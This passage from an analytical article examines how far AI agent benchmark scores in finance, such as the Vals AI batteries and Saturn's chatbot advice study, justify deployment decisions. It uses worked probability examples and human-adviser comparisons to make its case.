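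PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* takes its headline from an overall pass rate of 26.2% on another battery. The average on the hardest tasks was 2.6%, while OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, passed 42.4% of the 59 easier ones. The headline therefore depends on the mix of tasks. A company deciding what to delegate needs the pass rate for the tasks it has in mind, and with a pass rate of 42.4% it would still have to check all of the agent's work.

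Testing companies also have an interest in the results. Vals AI licenses a set of 450 questions to customers, and it does best when models are good enough for firms to want them but unreliable enough for firms to want them tested. A finding that agents are promising but not ready suits its business, as does a harder version of the benchmark. Harder versions also serve a legitimate purpose, because a test that every model passes no longer separates them. a16z, which invested in Vals AI, makes a similar point in *Investing in Vals*, acknowledging that a model can "look brilliant on a leaderboard" and still struggle with messy work.

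### Saturn's warning and the missing comparison

Consumer publications used Saturn's figures to warn readers. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* gave the warning in its headline, and Begeek's *Conseils financiers* (2026) told French readers that asking an AI what to do with their money could cost them dearly. The argument is that chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong, people act on the answers, and wrong answers lose them money, so people should not rely on chatbots.

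This argument relies mainly on the assumption that a failed answer leads to a loss, but Saturn did not measure losses. An answer could fail for leaving out one deadline that didn't apply to the person asking. The study also supports a better argument, because Randall reports that wrong answers came in the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones. If users can't tell them apart, even a 10% failure rate is a good reason for caution when a mistake is expensive. That argument would still apply to a much better model, whereas the 57% figure will soon be out of date.

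The warning also needs a comparison with what people would do instead of using a chatbot. Baxter reported that, according to Saturn's founders, a full round of regulated advice typically costs around £2,000. Someone who can't pay that may use a search engine, ask a relative, or do nothing. Saturn does not appear to have put its 121 questions to human advisers or to people using a search engine. Without those results, its figures can show that a chatbot is unreliable, but not that a person is better off without one.

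Readers must give their name, email address and company to download the study. Saturn, whose customers compete with free chatbots, wants its software to cut the cost of advice to £800. It also asks whether replacing "excessive regulation" with guardrails on language models would close the advice gap faster. A failure rate for chatbots doesn't show whether it would, because it doesn't measure what the existing rules cost or prevent.

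Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell relies less on the overall failure rate. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says she recommends professional advice for people who need substantial help but accepts AI for budgeting and basic research. That distinction would make sense whether the failure rate was 30% or 70%, because users can check and correct a budget, while one mistake with a pension or tax may be irreversible. Coles also said that some advisers had heard from clients who had followed strange suggestions from AI and wanted to know whether they had done any damage.

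King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* compared nine language models with 190 professional advisers, using the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, which could leave an investor up to £42,000 worse off per £100,000 over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility. However, the advisers' fees erased much of their advantage.

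Suppose an adviser's portfolio earns 6% a year before fees and a chatbot's earns 5%. Over 20 years, £100,000 grows to about £320,700 with the adviser and £265,300 with the chatbot, a difference of £55,400. An annual fee of 0.75% cuts the adviser's return to 5.25% and the difference to about £12,900. A good adviser may still be worth the fee for helping with tax or stopping a client from selling in a panic, but a comparison of portfolios would not include either.

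Aon, a firm that advises on pensions, ran a test that came closer to real advice. It ran real cases through an AI and compared the results with the advice the pension scheme members had received, as Marchant (2026) reported in *Aon research points to ‘mixed’ results on AI investment advice*. The AI sometimes gave clear explanations and sometimes got calculations wrong. This design at least tests whether the AI would have served the same person as well as the adviser did.

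The same score can support opposite conclusions about deployment, depending on whom the agent is compared with. The best agent in *FinGAIA* (2025) beat people without financial training but was far behind experts. A critic can use that result to argue against replacing advisers with agents, while a supporter can use it to argue for offering agents to people who have no adviser.

Others object that the tests behind such warnings use the wrong product. A critic of an earlier Which? study, quoted in MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*, compared using a general chatbot for personal advice to asking a GP to perform heart surgery. The critic wanted the public to learn to use AI well instead of being told to avoid it. But general chatbots are what most people use, so a public warning should be based on tests of them. The objection is stronger if someone uses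 the results to argue against a specialist product that nobody tested.

### The case for relying on batteries, and its limits

The best argument for batteries is that firms have to base deployment decisions on something, and the usual alternative is a demonstration by the supplier. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks would complete three randomly chosen tasks only about 22% of the time, but a supplier who chooses the tasks can show three successes every time. A fixed battery also counts the failures and gives every agent the same tasks.

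Batteries are also cheap to run. At o3's cost of $3.79 per question, all 537 questions of the original Finance Agent Benchmark would cost about $2,000. At that price per agent, a firm could screen ten agents for less than the cost of a short pilot with staff, and reject the worst before any of them has access to client files.

Sceptics can reply that suppliers choose which battery to quote. If two models are equally good and there are five unrelated batteries, each model has a 97% chance of coming first on at least one (1 − 0.5⁵). Both developers can then truthfully advertise a win. A buyer can avoid this problem by choosing the battery and the pass mark before looking at any scores. The buyer should also test the product it would use. AllMind does not treat a result for an underlying model as evidence about a commercial research platform built on it, which is sensible because the platform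 may have different tools, data and instructions.

The best argument against task batteries is that a misleading score can be worse than no score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Standard Benchmarks Fail* that accuracy scores in finance can create an illusion of reliability. A manager might watch an agent less closely after seeing a score of 98% than if they knew nothing about it. Developers also have a reason to work on whatever the battery measures, so the score can rise while the dangers it leaves out stay the same.

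This is a strong objection to letting a score replace other evidence, but a weaker objection to testing itself. Managers who ignored test batteries would still see demonstrations, customer statements and adoption figures, which can also inspire false confidence and are harder to check than a score. A firm can also control the risk more easily if it decides in advance which decisions the score may affect. For example, it could use the score to decide which agents enter a supervised trial, and use only the trial results to decide how much supervision to remove.

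### Why failure can show more than success

An agent that cannot do something a role requires is unfit for the role, however well it does everything else. If the job includes finding clients' debts and an agent regularly misses them, high scores on tax questions can't make up for that. Success at one task removes only one reason to reject an agent, because an agent that finds every debt may still misread a trust deed or file one client's papers under another's name.

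Confirming that an agent meets a standard can also take many more tasks than rejecting it. Suppose a role can tolerate failures in at most 1% of cases. A tester needs 299 representative tasks without a failure to confirm that an agent meets this standard. Two failures in the first 12 tasks are enough to reject the agent with some confidence, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail at least twice only about 0.6% of the time.

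Passing still counts for something. Imagine that 20% of the agents on offer are fit for a role, that 95% of the fit ones pass a battery, and that 40% of the unfit ones do too. The probability that an agent is fit then changes as follows:

| Evidence | Probability that the agent is fit |
|---|---|
| Before the battery | 20% |
| Fails the battery | 2% |
| Passes the battery | 37% |
| Passes that battery and a similar one | 37% |
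| Passes that battery and one for missing debts | 85% |

An agent that fails the first battery is almost certainly unfit, but one that passes is still more likely to be unfit than fit. The fourth row shows the result if 95% of the agents that passed the first battery also pass the similar one, whether or not they are fit. The second pass is then no further evidence of fitness. The last row shows the result if only 10% of the unfit agents that passed the first battery would pass a test for missing debts, compared with 95% of the fit ones. Passing another test is therefore useful when it rules out a different way of being unfit, but it can't rule out ways that nobody has thought to test.

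In PYMNTS's *AI Faced the CFA Exam, But Can It Think Like an Analyst?*, Srikanth Jagabathula, a co-author of the NYU Stern study, said the first question is whether models have the capabilities at all. A model that fails a professional exam may lack knowledge the job requires, and one that passes can go on to harder tests. The Daily Upside called an estate-planning test "a different story" for AI.

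The low scores that AI agents got in 2025 were good reasons not to let those agents work alone, but they are weak evidence about later ones. Even the same model can pass a test it once failed if a firm gives it better tools or clearer instructions. Anyone who claims that "AI agents" can't do a job should therefore say which agent and harness were tested, and when.

### When failure shows little

An agent's failure counts against it only if an agent fit for the role would probably have passed. The question about Centene's rebates in version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark shows how a fit agent might fail. The answer that received full marks began by stating that Centene owed no rebate company-wide. In another answer that Vals AI also published, the agent said that Centene owed rebates on some plans but would have owed none if the company were treated as a single plan. It calculated the same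 ratios and cited a news report that a Centene subsidiary had to pay $87.5 million in rebates in Missouri in September 2025.

This answer scored 60 because the model judges found that it did not say Centene owed no rebate in either year. Under the stricter all-pass rule it would fail completely, even though it put the legally relevant fact first. Failing a question like this may therefore be a sign of better judgement. A human analyst could have asked whether the question was about the company or its plans, but the original benchmark's instructions forbade the agent from interacting with the user.

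Failing a task is also weak evidence against deployment if the role doesn't require that task. An agent that adds columns of figures badly may be fit for a firm whose software does the adding. And if the agent failed because the test harness blocked a file it would have at work, the failure reflects the test setup rather than the agent's ability.

Suppose a battery is so faulty that fit agents pass only 50% of the time and unfit agents pass 30% of the time. If 20% of agents are fit to begin with, a pass raises the chance that an agent is fit to only 29%, and a fail lowers it to 15%, so neither result should change a firm's mind much.

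The most direct way to check a battery for this problem is to give the same tasks to qualified people. If experienced analysts pass 95% and an agent passes 60%, the agent is probably missing something important. If the analysts pass only 65%, either the test is faulty or the work is harder than the firm thought, and the agent's 60% is no reason to reject it in favour of a person.

A firm with a limited budget can have an expert reread a sample of the failed answers. Suppose an agent passes 270 of 450 questions, and the expert finds that 10 of 50 failed answers were defensible. If the passes were correct, the agent's real success rate is about 68% rather than 60%. The difference might change its ranking, but a firm that requires 95% before letting an agent work unchecked can still reject it.
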